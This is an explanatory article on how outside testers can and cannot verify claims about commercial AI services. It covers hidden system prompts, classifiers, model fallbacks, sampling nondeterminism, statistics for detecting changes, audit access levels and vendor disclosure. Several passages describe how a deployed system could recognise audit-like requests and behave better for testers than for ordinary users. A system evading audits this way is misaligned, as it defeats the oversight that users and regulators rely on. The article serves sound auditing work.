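# Checking claims about how commercial AI models behave when vendors do not disclose how they deploy them

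## What is served behind a model name

Most users of commercial AI models access them as a service. They type a message into a chat website or phone app, or their program sends one through a programming interface (API), and a company's computers return an answer. That company is the vendor, whether or not it also trained the model. The vendor decides which model answers each request and which instructions, filters, limits and settings apply. These rules make up its deployment policy, and vendors publish only parts of it.

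Users, journalists and researchers often claim that a commercial AI service refuses a certain kind of question, has got worse since the spring, or now runs on a cheaper model that the vendor substituted without announcing it. An outsider can check some of these claims by sending requests and recording the answers, but others depend on facts that only the vendor has. Telling which claims an outsider can check requires some idea of what happens between the message and the answer, because the name on the screen covers much more than one model.

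### From message to answer

A vendor knows which account sent each request and can treat accounts differently under one model name. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes an example from Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. A safeguard called preserved thinking stops API users from editing the model's earlier context, but it applies only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Two researchers whose accounts were created a month apart may therefore correctly report different behaviour. Customers can also restrict where their requests are processed. On its product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic offers US-only processing for a 10% surcharge.

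The service then places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's words. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 such prompts from 62 vendors, most of which outsiders had extracted or reconstructed. For five Claude models, they compared the prompt Anthropic publishes with a leaked one. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the leaked text was about tools. They could not verify the leaks, but in four of the five pairs the leaked prompt contained between 76% and 94% of the published prompt's five-word sequences (38% in the fifth), which is some evidence that the leaks are genuine. A published system prompt is therefore probably a fraction of what the model receives, and the vendor can rewrite any of it without renaming the model.

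The input filter comes next. It is usually a classifier, a program that sorts requests into permitted and suspect. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company runs classifiers on every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and they also screen whatever else the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results. The same typed question can therefore pass for one user and be flagged for another whose memory holds something suspicious. A vendor can retrain a classifier or change its threshold at any time, and Anthropic says it is still refining its own, partly by considering "account trust signals".

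Routing sends the request to a particular model or configuration. The vendor's rules may base the route on the filter's result, the user's plan, the load on the servers or how difficult the question appears.

A host can store a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing time. This is called quantization, and it can change the model's answers. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found two companies hosting the same weights, those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Together AI discloses that it serves them in a four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose its precision.

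The vendor also controls how much intermediate reasoning the model may produce before it answers. Developers cannot switch reasoning off in Opus 5.5, but they can adjust the effort setting. Most of the benchmark results on Anthropic's product page come from the maximum setting, so they do not describe the model at lower settings. If the model can search the web or open files, its answers also depend on those tools, and the vendor can add or remove tools or replace the search index.

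An output filter may stop the answer partway through. The display may shorten the model's reasoning to a summary, and it may or may not label the answer with a model name.

### Model, system and surface

Abraham and Bucknall sort such changes into layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights through further training, quantization, or distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The system layer covers changes to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tool access, routing policies, the computing budget for an answer, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. The surface layer covers differences between a vendor's chatbot and its API, and the replacement of one model by another mid-session.

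The list does not mention account settings. They seem to belong in the system layer, since they mostly determine which filters and limits apply. The categories also overlap. For example, a rule that sends a flagged conversation to another model is both a routing policy and a mid-session substitution.

A model name is only loosely tied to what a user gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents the two as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards, so one set of weights has two names and the difference lies in the system layer. The earlier Claude Fable 5 kept its name when its safeguards changed. In the change log of that model's system card, Anthropic records that it altered the safeguards on requests about developing frontier language models, and those requests now trigger a switch to an Opus model. Anthropic disclosed the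 change, but a developer who watched only the model name would have missed it.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name that the vendor can switch from one snapshot to another.

The standard example is deepseek-chat, a model name in the API of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has been available continuously since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. When DeepSeek upgraded both deepseek-chat and a second name, deepseek-coder, to DeepSeek V2.5, it kept both names so that older programs would still work.

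DeepSeek published release notes for these updates, so a reader can work out which version was current on a given day. The updates were therefore not silent as Abraham and Bucknall define the term, which covers only changes that no disclosure ties to a named version and an effective date. But if a researcher reports testing "deepseek-chat" without giving dates, readers cannot tell which version was tested.

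A model name's format doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used undated identifiers for fixed snapshots, so claude-opus-5-5 may look like an alias without being one. A snapshot also fixes only the model layer, and the vendor can still change the filters and routing rules around it. The served-model string, which is the name returned with an API response, is the vendor's own statement. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine vendors and found that none gives outsiders a way to verify it.

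### When another model answers

Vendors announce some of their routing. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, evaluated Claude Fable 5 with a "fallback" that can pass flagged messages to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Its page for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, includes the fallback in the label "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)". The company also lists a configuration of Opus 5.5 "with fallback".

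Anthropic sets out on its help page which model answers when a classifier flags a request:

| Flagged subject | User selected Opus 5.5 | User selected Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Development of frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extraction of the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

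The question about a software vulnerability is a borderline case under the cybersecurity rule. Help Net Security reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes a narrower rule, in which flagged requests include exploit generation and penetration testing, while secure coding stays with the newer models.

In the apps, this switching is on by default. The user sees a notice, the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. If the user has turned the feature off, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that API developers must opt in to the fallback, and that without it a flagged request returns an ordinary response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The same words sent to the same model name can therefore produce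 an answer from Opus 4.8 in the app and a refusal through the API.

Inspect, the testing tool of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can request the fallback only on some hosts. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks* page, Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning when the model runs on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft's Azure.

Two details of the API can mislead a careful tester. First, if a classifier interrupts an answer mid-stream, the opening message has already named the requested model. A program that logs only this name will attribute the whole text to the wrong model; it must read the later records to detect the switch. Second, the API uses what Anthropic calls sticky routing. After a fallback, it stores for about an hour which model served the conversation and may send later turns to that model without trying the requested one. The fallback model may then answer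 a harmless question because of something earlier in the conversation. The response still names the model that answered, but Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model.

Safeguards and fallback models affect benchmark scores. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, and when they intervened, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 completed the task. Anthropic says this probably lowered the results. The automation company Zapier ran one of the listed benchmarks without fallback models and counted each intervention as a failure. Evaluators had already differed in this way over Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis published blended scores, while Vals AI published one set that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different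 services under the same model name.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Even if the vendor changes nothing at all, the same request can produce different text. The main reason is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The service turns the scores into probabilities,

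$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws the next token at random according to them. The temperature $T$ controls the spread. A high value gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and as $T$ approaches zero nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token. At a setting of zero the service simply takes that token each time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

On real servers, greedy decoding often gives different text for the same prompt, although in principle it should be repeatable. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the last digit. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each small addition is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A model performs an enormous number of additions, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how the tiny differences usually leave the top token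 unchanged but can swap two candidates that are almost tied, after which the rest of the text may diverge.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) discusses an explanation by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab for why the order of addition varies between runs, which rounding alone does not explain. A server processes a user's prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The computation may be repeatable for any given batch, but the user cannot control who else is sending requests at that moment. Setting a seed, the number that fixes the random draws, does not help because it affects only the sampling.

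Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that results under greedy decoding differed significantly when the batch size, number of graphics processors or type of processor changed, particularly with the common 16-bit format BF16. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt routines whose results do not depend on the batch. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a vendor uses them.

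Two different answers to the same prompt are therefore no evidence that the vendor changed anything. A tester needs to collect enough answers on each occasion to see how much they vary when the vendor has changed nothing.

### What kind of claim is it?

Suppose that on October 5 a tester sends 100 questions about vaccines to a service through its API, keeps the prompts, settings and served-model strings, and gets 12 refusals. This result is a descriptive finding, which is a statement of how often a named service gave a certain kind of response under recorded conditions, without the reason for it.

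If the same test gave 3 refusals in August, the tester may want to claim a change. That claim requires two descriptive findings from comparable conditions and a difference larger than ordinary variation would produce. Saying that the vendor tightened its filter is a claim about cause, and the evidence for it is thin, because an edited system prompt or an alias that moved to a new snapshot could equally have increased the refusals. Saying that the vendor wanted to please a regulator is a claim about intent, which needs more evidence still. Even proof that the filter had changed would not establish intent, since a faulty update can produce the same refusals as a deliberate decision.

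These claims can concern whether a behaviour occurred, how widely a finding applies, or what caused the behaviour. A screenshot of a chatbot naming a rival company as its maker is weak evidence that the behaviour occurred, because the user may have told it to say so earlier in the conversation. A complete log is better evidence. How widely a finding applies depends on what was measured. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback in about 8% of its tasks with Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic gave a figure of fewer than 5% of sessions. The figures are compatible, because Artificial Analysis's tests contained many science questions and a task is not a session, but neither can be used in place of the other. If a coding assistant starts making more mistakes, the cause could be the weights, the reasoning effort or the system prompt, and the answer may have to come from the vendor, as it eventually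 did for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

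## What outputs alone can and cannot establish

The answers that a tester collects under one model name may come from several configurations. Number them k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where each combines a set of weights with its own hidden instructions, filters and settings. The tester sends a request x in a context c, which covers the account, the surface, the earlier conversation and anything else that the vendor's rules take into account. The probability of receiving the response y is then

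$$P(y \mid x, c) = \sum_k r_k(x, c)\, P_k(y \mid x, s_k)$$

Here $r_k(x, c)$ is the probability that the vendor's rules send this request to configuration k, $s_k$ stands for that configuration's hidden instructions, and $P_k$ gives the probability of each response once the request reaches it. Statisticians call this weighted blend a mixture.

A tester can estimate the left side by sending the same request many times and counting the responses, but can't see the terms on the right. Abraham and Bucknall note that no vendor in their sample discloses in its API responses how it routed a request, and that outsiders cannot inspect production system prompts. Anthropic's fallback labels are a partial exception, but they don't give the routing probabilities.

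*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version of the formula, in which a dishonest vendor answers with the advertised model with probability p and with a cheaper substitute otherwise. The vendor could also raise p whenever requests look like an audit, for instance because they repeat a prompt or come from a known benchmark. Testers would then get the advertised model more often than ordinary users do.

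### Two explanations for the same rise in refusals

Suppose that a service refused 10% of a tester's requests in August and 28% in October. Perhaps the vendor installed new weights that refuse 28% of the time. Or perhaps the weights are the same as before, and the vendor now routes 20% of requests to a configuration that refuses everything. The old model still refuses a tenth of the other 80%, so the total is

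$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.28$$

The difference matters to developers, since pinning the August snapshot would protect them only against the new weights.

Assume first that the vendor routes each request at random, and that in August every prompt had the same 10% chance of a refusal. With new weights, each request now has a 28% chance of a refusal, independent of the other requests. With random routing, the outcome depends on both the route and the old model's decision, but the chance of a refusal is still 28% and independent for each request. Every sequence of refusals and answers therefore has the same probability under both explanations. Two refusals in a row, for example, have a probability of 0.28 × 0.28, or 7.8%, either way. Sending a million requests would measure the 28% very precisely but would not help distinguish the two explanations.

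This result assumes that the tester records only whether the service refused. The full text may provide more evidence. If a filter returns a fixed sentence while the model words its refusals freely, the tester will see two kinds of refusal. This is a useful clue but not conclusive, since a vendor can train new weights to use a fixed sentence, or word a filter's refusals in the model's style. Even with full texts, one statistical test that Cai and colleagues tried did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy of the same model.

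Lowering the temperature can help distinguish a single configuration from a mix of configurations in one special case. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns that lowering the temperature can change the rate a tester wants to measure. If a model's first token decides whether it refuses, and refusal has a 28% probability on every prompt, the model never refuses at temperature zero because refusal is the less likely choice. But if 20% of requests go to a configuration that refuses everything, that configuration will still refuse them at temperature zero. Many services don't let users set the temperature, however, and a model that reasons before it answers doesn't decide on its first token.

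A tester can also compare refusal rates across different prompts. If the vendor sends a random 20% of all requests to a configuration that always refuses, even a harmless prompt will have a refusal rate of at least 20%. The probability of getting twenty answers in a row to a question about the boiling point of water would then be about 1%, so such a run is good evidence against random routing at that rate. It isn't evidence for new weights in particular, because the vendor may be routing requests by some other rule.

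### What repeating a prompt adds

Now suppose the routing rule depends on the prompt, so that the same fifth of prompts always goes to the refusing configuration. The tester can detect this by sending each prompt three times. If every prompt has a 28% chance of refusal, about 2.2% of prompts (0.28 cubed) will be refused all three times. If the same fifth always goes to the refusing configuration, the figure is 20.1%, which includes a few other prompts refused three times by chance. With 71 prompts, the tester should expect one or two prompts with three refusals in the first case and about 14 in the second.

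Two repeats would show a difference in this example, but two are not enough in general. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, studied groups of observations in which each group comes from a single component of the mixture. They proved that groups of 2m − 1 observations uniquely determine any mixture of m components, and that for every m there are some mixtures that groups of 2m − 2 do not determine. With two configurations, the tester therefore needs three repeats of each prompt.

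The refusal example shows why two repeats per prompt can be too few. The three unknowns are the share of prompts that go to one configuration and the refusal rate of each configuration. Two repeats give only two independent quantities, the overall refusal rate and the share of prompts with two refusals. If 36% of prompts have a refusal rate of 76% and the rest have a rate of 1%, the overall rate is again 28% and 20.8% of prompts get two refusals, exactly as when a fifth of prompts always get a refusal. Three repeats distinguish the two cases, because 15.8% of prompts get three refusals in the new case and 20.1% in the old one.

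The theorem assumes a tester can send an unlimited number of prompts, so it establishes a minimum number of repeats but not how many prompts are enough. It also requires all repeats of a prompt to come from the same configuration, so it doesn't apply if the vendor routes each request at random or changes its routing rule between repeats.

Repeated tests can show that refusals concentrate on certain prompts. That rules out new weights that refuse every prompt 28% of the time, but not new weights that have learned to refuse that particular fifth of prompts. A single model can easily behave this way. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested one fixed model, Llama 3.1 8B, with no vendor routing, on 876 harmful prompts in 20 configurations of its sampling settings. The model made the same decision all 20 times for 68% of the prompts, and 83.1% of all its responses were refusals. It must therefore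 have refused most of the consistent prompts every time. Finding such prompts on a commercial service shows that the decision to refuse depends on the prompt, but not which part of the system makes it.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Before looking for a cause, the tester has to show that the rate changed at all. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions that a comparison requires. For a yes-or-no outcome, with prompts drawn separately for each wave of testing, it reduces to

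$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates in the two waves. The z terms express how much error the tester accepts. By convention, a tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting a real change. The z terms are then 1.96 and 0.84, and for a starting rate of 10% the formula gives these numbers:

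| Rate in the second wave | Independent prompts needed per wave |
|---|---|
| 28% | about 71 |
| 20% | about 197 |
| 15% | about 683 |
| 13% | about 1,770 |

The number of prompts needed rises steeply as the change shrinks because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A change of 3 points is a sixth the size of a change of 18 points, but detecting it takes about 25 times as many prompts. The factor is 25 rather than 36 because rates near 13% are a little less variable than rates near 28%. A journalist with an afternoon and a chat window can therefore detect large changes but not small ones. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that does this calculation and can also simulate comparisons in which the same items are hard for both models.

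The vaccine test recorded 3 refusals in 100 questions in August and 12 in 100 in October. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is roughly 2 to 16 percentage points. If the questions were independent, the tester can reasonably report an increase, but the interval is too wide to estimate its size precisely.

Using the same prompts in both waves often saves effort, because the tester can compare each prompt's results across waves. In an example of Miller's where the scores of two models have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third. It doesn't help if all prompts have the same refusal rate, because no prompts are then harder or easier than others. A commercial vendor that wanted to recognise an audit could also look for the repeated prompts.

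Testers who make many comparisons need stricter thresholds. If nothing has changed and a tester compares refusal rates on twenty unrelated topics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. *evalci* corrects for this across all the comparisons made. Repeated audits over time have the same problem, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out, and it gets worse when nobody has fixed the number of audits in advance.

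A tester may also want to report that something never happened. If a behaviour has a true rate of $\varepsilon$ per run, the chance of seeing it at least once in m independent runs is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^m$$

With 20 runs, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once reaches 95% when its rate $\varepsilon$ is 13.9%. A tester or user who never sees it in 20 runs can therefore exclude rates above 13.9% with 95% one-sided confidence, but cannot exclude a rate of one in ten. The limit falls to about 3% after 100 runs without it and about 1% after 300.

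### Why repeats do not count as new prompts

All these numbers refer to independent prompts, and it's tempting to reach them by sending ten prompts ten times each. Miller explains why this fails. Each prompt has its own long-run refusal rate, and each response to it varies randomly around that rate. If the tester draws n prompts and sends each one K times, the variance of the estimated overall rate is

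$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

where Var(x) measures how much the prompts differ from one another and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average random variation within a prompt. More repeats shrink only the second term. In Miller's illustration, where the prompts' rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer to each prompt cuts the variance by a third and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

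Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which the variance exceeds that of an independent sample of the same size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies it to repeated answers:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of answers per prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. In the example where a fifth of prompts always get a refusal and the rest get one 10% of the time, $\rho$ is about 0.64. Ten prompts with ten answers each have a design effect of 6.8, so the 100 answers give about as much precision as 15 independent ones. The true standard error is 11.7 percentage points, but a tester who treated the answers as independent would report 4.5.

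Prompts that merely resemble one another cause the same problem. When Miller recalculated standard errors for results on existing benchmarks, accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions but only 588 passages. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Fifty paraphrases of one question about vaccines are likewise much closer to one prompt than to fifty. Formulas can correct for such clusters, but they tend to understate the error when there are too few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50.

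The best way to use a limited number of requests depends on the question. With 300 requests, a tester who wants the overall refusal rate should send 300 different prompts once each. A tester who wants to know whether refusals depend on the prompt would do better to send 100 prompts three times each. Each repeat should start a new conversation so that sticky routing cannot carry over from an earlier turn.

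Results also vary with how the tester decides what counts as a refusal. *The Instability of Safety* used language models as judges to classify the responses. With one judge, 32% of the prompts got differing decisions, and with another, 27.3% did. A tester who changes judges between two waves of testing may mistake the resulting difference for a change in the service.

### From the tested prompts to all users

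Suppose that a tester has measured two types of request well. The service fails on 10% of legal questions and 2% of cooking questions. In a test with equal numbers of each, the failure rate is 6%. If 5% of what users actually send is legal and 95% is about cooking, the rate that they experience is

$$0.05 \times 10\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 2.4\%$$

Both figures are correct, but more testing can't turn the first into the second. That requires each type's share of the vendor's traffic, which only the vendor has. Without it, the tester can say that the rate for all users lies between 2% and 10%, if these two types cover all the traffic. The tester would also need the share of traffic from each kind of account, app and subscription plan, because the refusal rate may differ between them.

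New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules tell auditors to use historical data from real applicants, and allow made-up test data only when there is too little historical data. Cen and Alur argue that an auditor who knows the distribution of applicants may only need to query the tool, because the law concerns selection rates, which simple sampling can estimate. An outsider testing a chatbot can also query it, but doesn't know the distribution of inputs it receives from real users.

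In the single-author preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out how wrong a tester can be in the worst case, where a model misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs that are rare in the test and common in use. One example is a model tested on texts with almost no abusive language, then used by people who write abusively most of the time. Suppose that triggers make up 0.1% of test inputs and 20% of real ones, and that the model always fails on them and never elsewhere. A test with 100 random inputs has a 90% chance of containing no triggers, in which case the results look just like those of a safe model. Srivastava's bound implies that for any method of estimating the real failure rate, there is a model for which the average error is at least 4.5 percentage points.

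That limit applies to testers who draw their inputs at random from a fixed collection. Someone who suspects that abusive language is the trigger can write abusive messages. For testers who choose their own inputs, Srivastava gets a comparably strong result only by assuming that the deployed system responds to a secret signal that the testers cannot compute. An ordinary account rule can have much the same effect in a commercial chatbot. If a vendor loosens a filter for long-standing business customers, a researcher with a new account cannot reproduce the outputs those customers get, whatever the researcher types.

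### What further access would add

Some of these gaps would close if vendors gave outsiders more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. Black-box access lets auditors send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of the sampled tokens. White-box access lets auditors examine the weights and internal activations and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how a company built and deployed the system, including its code, documentation and internal test results.

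Some researchers argue that audits should not rest on queries alone. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they try those that seem relevant and miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. No finite number of queries can prove that a failure never occurs without assumptions about the system. Auditors who can only send queries and read outputs also cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. Asking the model why it refused is little help, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

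The point about filters applies most directly to the rise in refusals, though it does not hold in every case. A developer who receives Anthropic's "refusal" label can see that a classifier intervened, but only because Anthropic chose to report it. The developer cannot check whether Anthropic labels every such case.

Access to the weights would settle part of the question. An auditor could run the August and October weights on the same prompts with the same instructions. If the refusal rate was 10% for both, the extra refusals would have to come from elsewhere in the system. But the weights contain no routing rule, and the auditor would still have to take the vendor's word that these were the weights it had deployed. In the formula, the weights let an auditor study $P_k$ under instructions the auditor chooses, but the actual $r_k$ and $s_k$ are deployment information.

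Much of the technical evidence Casper and colleagues present concerns weights. They report, for example, that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on an open model, whose weights the attackers could inspect, and then transferred. This is good evidence that access to weights helps people find failures. They also discuss an auditor who wants to show that a model does not flatter its users' political views. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect examples in which it didn't. It would be stronger evidence if the auditor could not tell from the model's internal activations whether a user was conservative or liberal. But that evidence would cover only the model, and a routing rule could still sort users by their politics before the model received their requests. The outside-the-box information that Casper and colleagues also ask for, especially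 deployment details, seems more useful than the weights for explaining a change in a commercial service.

Cen and Alur argue that a meaningful audit requires at least the ability to query the system, mainly because the answers show what the finished system actually did. The same training data or training procedure can produce many models that behave differently, so inspecting the data or procedure only tells an auditor what a system might do.

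This reply is right about whether a behaviour occurs, and Casper and colleagues agree that black-box methods can show that failures exist. One complete, genuine log of a refusal establishes that the service refused that request, whatever the values of $r_k$ and $s_k$. Access to the weights could not replace the log, because a refusal that someone reproduces on a private copy of the model may never have reached a user.

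Cen and Alur go further, saying that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. For a commercial service, that is true only if the vendor treats the auditor like any other customer, and Cen and Alur list protection against manipulated audits among the problems still to solve. They also concede that an auditor cannot learn from queries what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much more access an auditor needs, which they say depends on what the auditor is trying to prove.

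They therefore treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption about whether the company complied with a rule. If the auditor presumes compliance, weak evidence leaves that presumption in place and the company has no reason to disclose more. If the auditor presumes a violation, the company has to produce evidence to clear itself. Failing to reject either presumption does not prove it true. Suppose the vendor in the refusal example had promised developers never to route their requests to another configuration. The 28% refusal rate is consistent with a vendor that kept this promise but installed new weights, and also with one that broke it. An auditor who presumed compliance would have no grounds to reject that presumption, while one who presumed a violation could ask the vendor for its routing logs.

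## What vendors publish and what outsiders may check

Few outside testers will ever see a vendor's routing logs, so most have to rely on the system cards, changelogs, retirement schedules and terms of service that vendors publish. System cards report how a vendor tested a model and what safeguards it added. These documents sometimes suggest why a model's behavior changed, which testers can't determine from outputs alone. For example, if a tester measures more refusals in October than in August, and the vendor's changelog records a new safety filter on September 12, the filter is a possible cause.

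### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall measured how often vendors publish such information. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, such as Together AI and Amazon's Bedrock. Its 29 questions are about version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, model retirement, links between safety evaluations and served versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. Four more questions apply only to hosts.

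One person scored every company from public documents and ordinary API access, recording a source and a quoted passage for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies again, so nobody knows how often a second scorer would have agreed. Where all nine vendors got zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples, which makes those zeros more credible than if one reader had simply found nothing. A zero still means only that a vendor published no evidence of a practice, which it may follow internally.

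The nine vendors averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though Meta restricted access to its API for part of the study. Cohere got 22 points, but the questions about chatbots did not apply to it, so it earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI did. The results on single questions matter more to a tester than the totals:

| What an outsider can find | Vendors, out of nine |
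|---|---|
| Versioned model identifiers | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of an identifier fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to trace a response to the evaluation that describes it | 0 |
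| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 |

Eight of the nine vendors keep a changelog, but they record new models and prices much more consistently than changes to existing models. The paper gives both four and three as the number of vendors that document changes in how an existing version behaves. Either number is fewer than half of the nine, so a tester who finds no changelog entry for September cannot conclude that nothing changed that month.

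Chatbot users get even less information. None of the seven vendors with both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot runs, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. What customers get also depends on the host. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but Bedrock listed the model until September 10, so for 143 days a claim that it was no longer available was true or false depending on where the customer bought access.

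### Tracing a GPT-5 response

OpenAI's GPT-5 is among the best-documented systems in the sample, and Abraham and Bucknall use it to show where evaluations cannot be linked to the service. Suppose an auditor sends an API request to the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 and wants to know how that system performed in OpenAI's safety tests.

The GPT-5 system card lists safety scores by category for several variants. OpenAI calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but these labels refer to families of models. OpenAI does not specify which dated snapshot it tested under each label, so the scores may come from the August 7 snapshot or from another one.

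The auditor then tries to find out which content rules applied during the tests. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service, and OpenAI doesn't tie revisions of these policies to snapshots, so the auditor can't tell which revision governed the tested system or whether the same rules govern the system that answered the request.

The remaining option is to repeat the tests on the August 7 snapshot. OpenAI's terms restrict benchmarking for competing systems, which rules this out for some auditors. Others could compare their scores with the published ones, but a close match would show only that the snapshot and the system originally tested behave alike on those tests.

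OpenAI could repair the first break by adding a snapshot name to the card. The auditor would still have to take OpenAI's word that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name match those OpenAI tested. Anthropic has come closest to identifying the version it tested. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But it reports some results on dangerous capabilities as the highest across several internal snapshots, including versions with the safeguards removed. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the result may not describe the model customers use. Abraham and Bucknall therefore give Anthropic only partial credit.

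Six of the nine vendors document that they repeat safety evaluations for major releases, but an outsider cannot link the published results to a particular response. None of this suggests that vendors skip safety testing.

### What vendors promise about their models

A dated identifier is useful to a tester only while the vendor keeps serving the same thing under it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined what vendors commit to in 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral, Anthropic and Together AI, all accessed on October 29, 2026. One person sorted the passages into seven categories with the help of a language model, so this analysis also lacks a measure of agreement between coders. But the coding table is public, and readers can check each entry against its source.

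For models in general release, the stated notice before retirement ranges from none to six months:

| Firm | Stated minimum notice | Notice given for a model in the study | What the contract allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) | Updates to the service; customers may leave if it loses material functionality |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) | Discontinuation after "reasonable" notice |
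| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service | Termination on 30 days' notice |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is on record (DeepSeek-V3.1) | No guarantee of stability without an order form |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Discontinuation of any API at any time |

Facchini could compare stated and actual notice of a model's retirement in two cases, and in both the vendor gave half the notice it had stated. Mistral announced on February 27, 2026, that it would retire Mistral Large 2411, and did so on May 31. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026, that it would shut down its April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's policy permits shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Two cases are too few to estimate how often vendors miss their notice periods, but they show that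 customers can't rely on those periods.

Customers also have little contractual protection. Facchini found no contract that promises a stable model or advance notice of changes to a particular model. Anthropic's 60-day notice period, for example, appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, and a vendor can edit its documentation at any time. Large customers may negotiate better terms privately, but these would not appear in a study of public documents.

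All of the stated periods are shorter than a year. This matters in New York City, where an employer can rely on a bias audit of its hiring software for up to a year. If the software uses a vendor's model, the vendor can retire that model several months before the audit expires.

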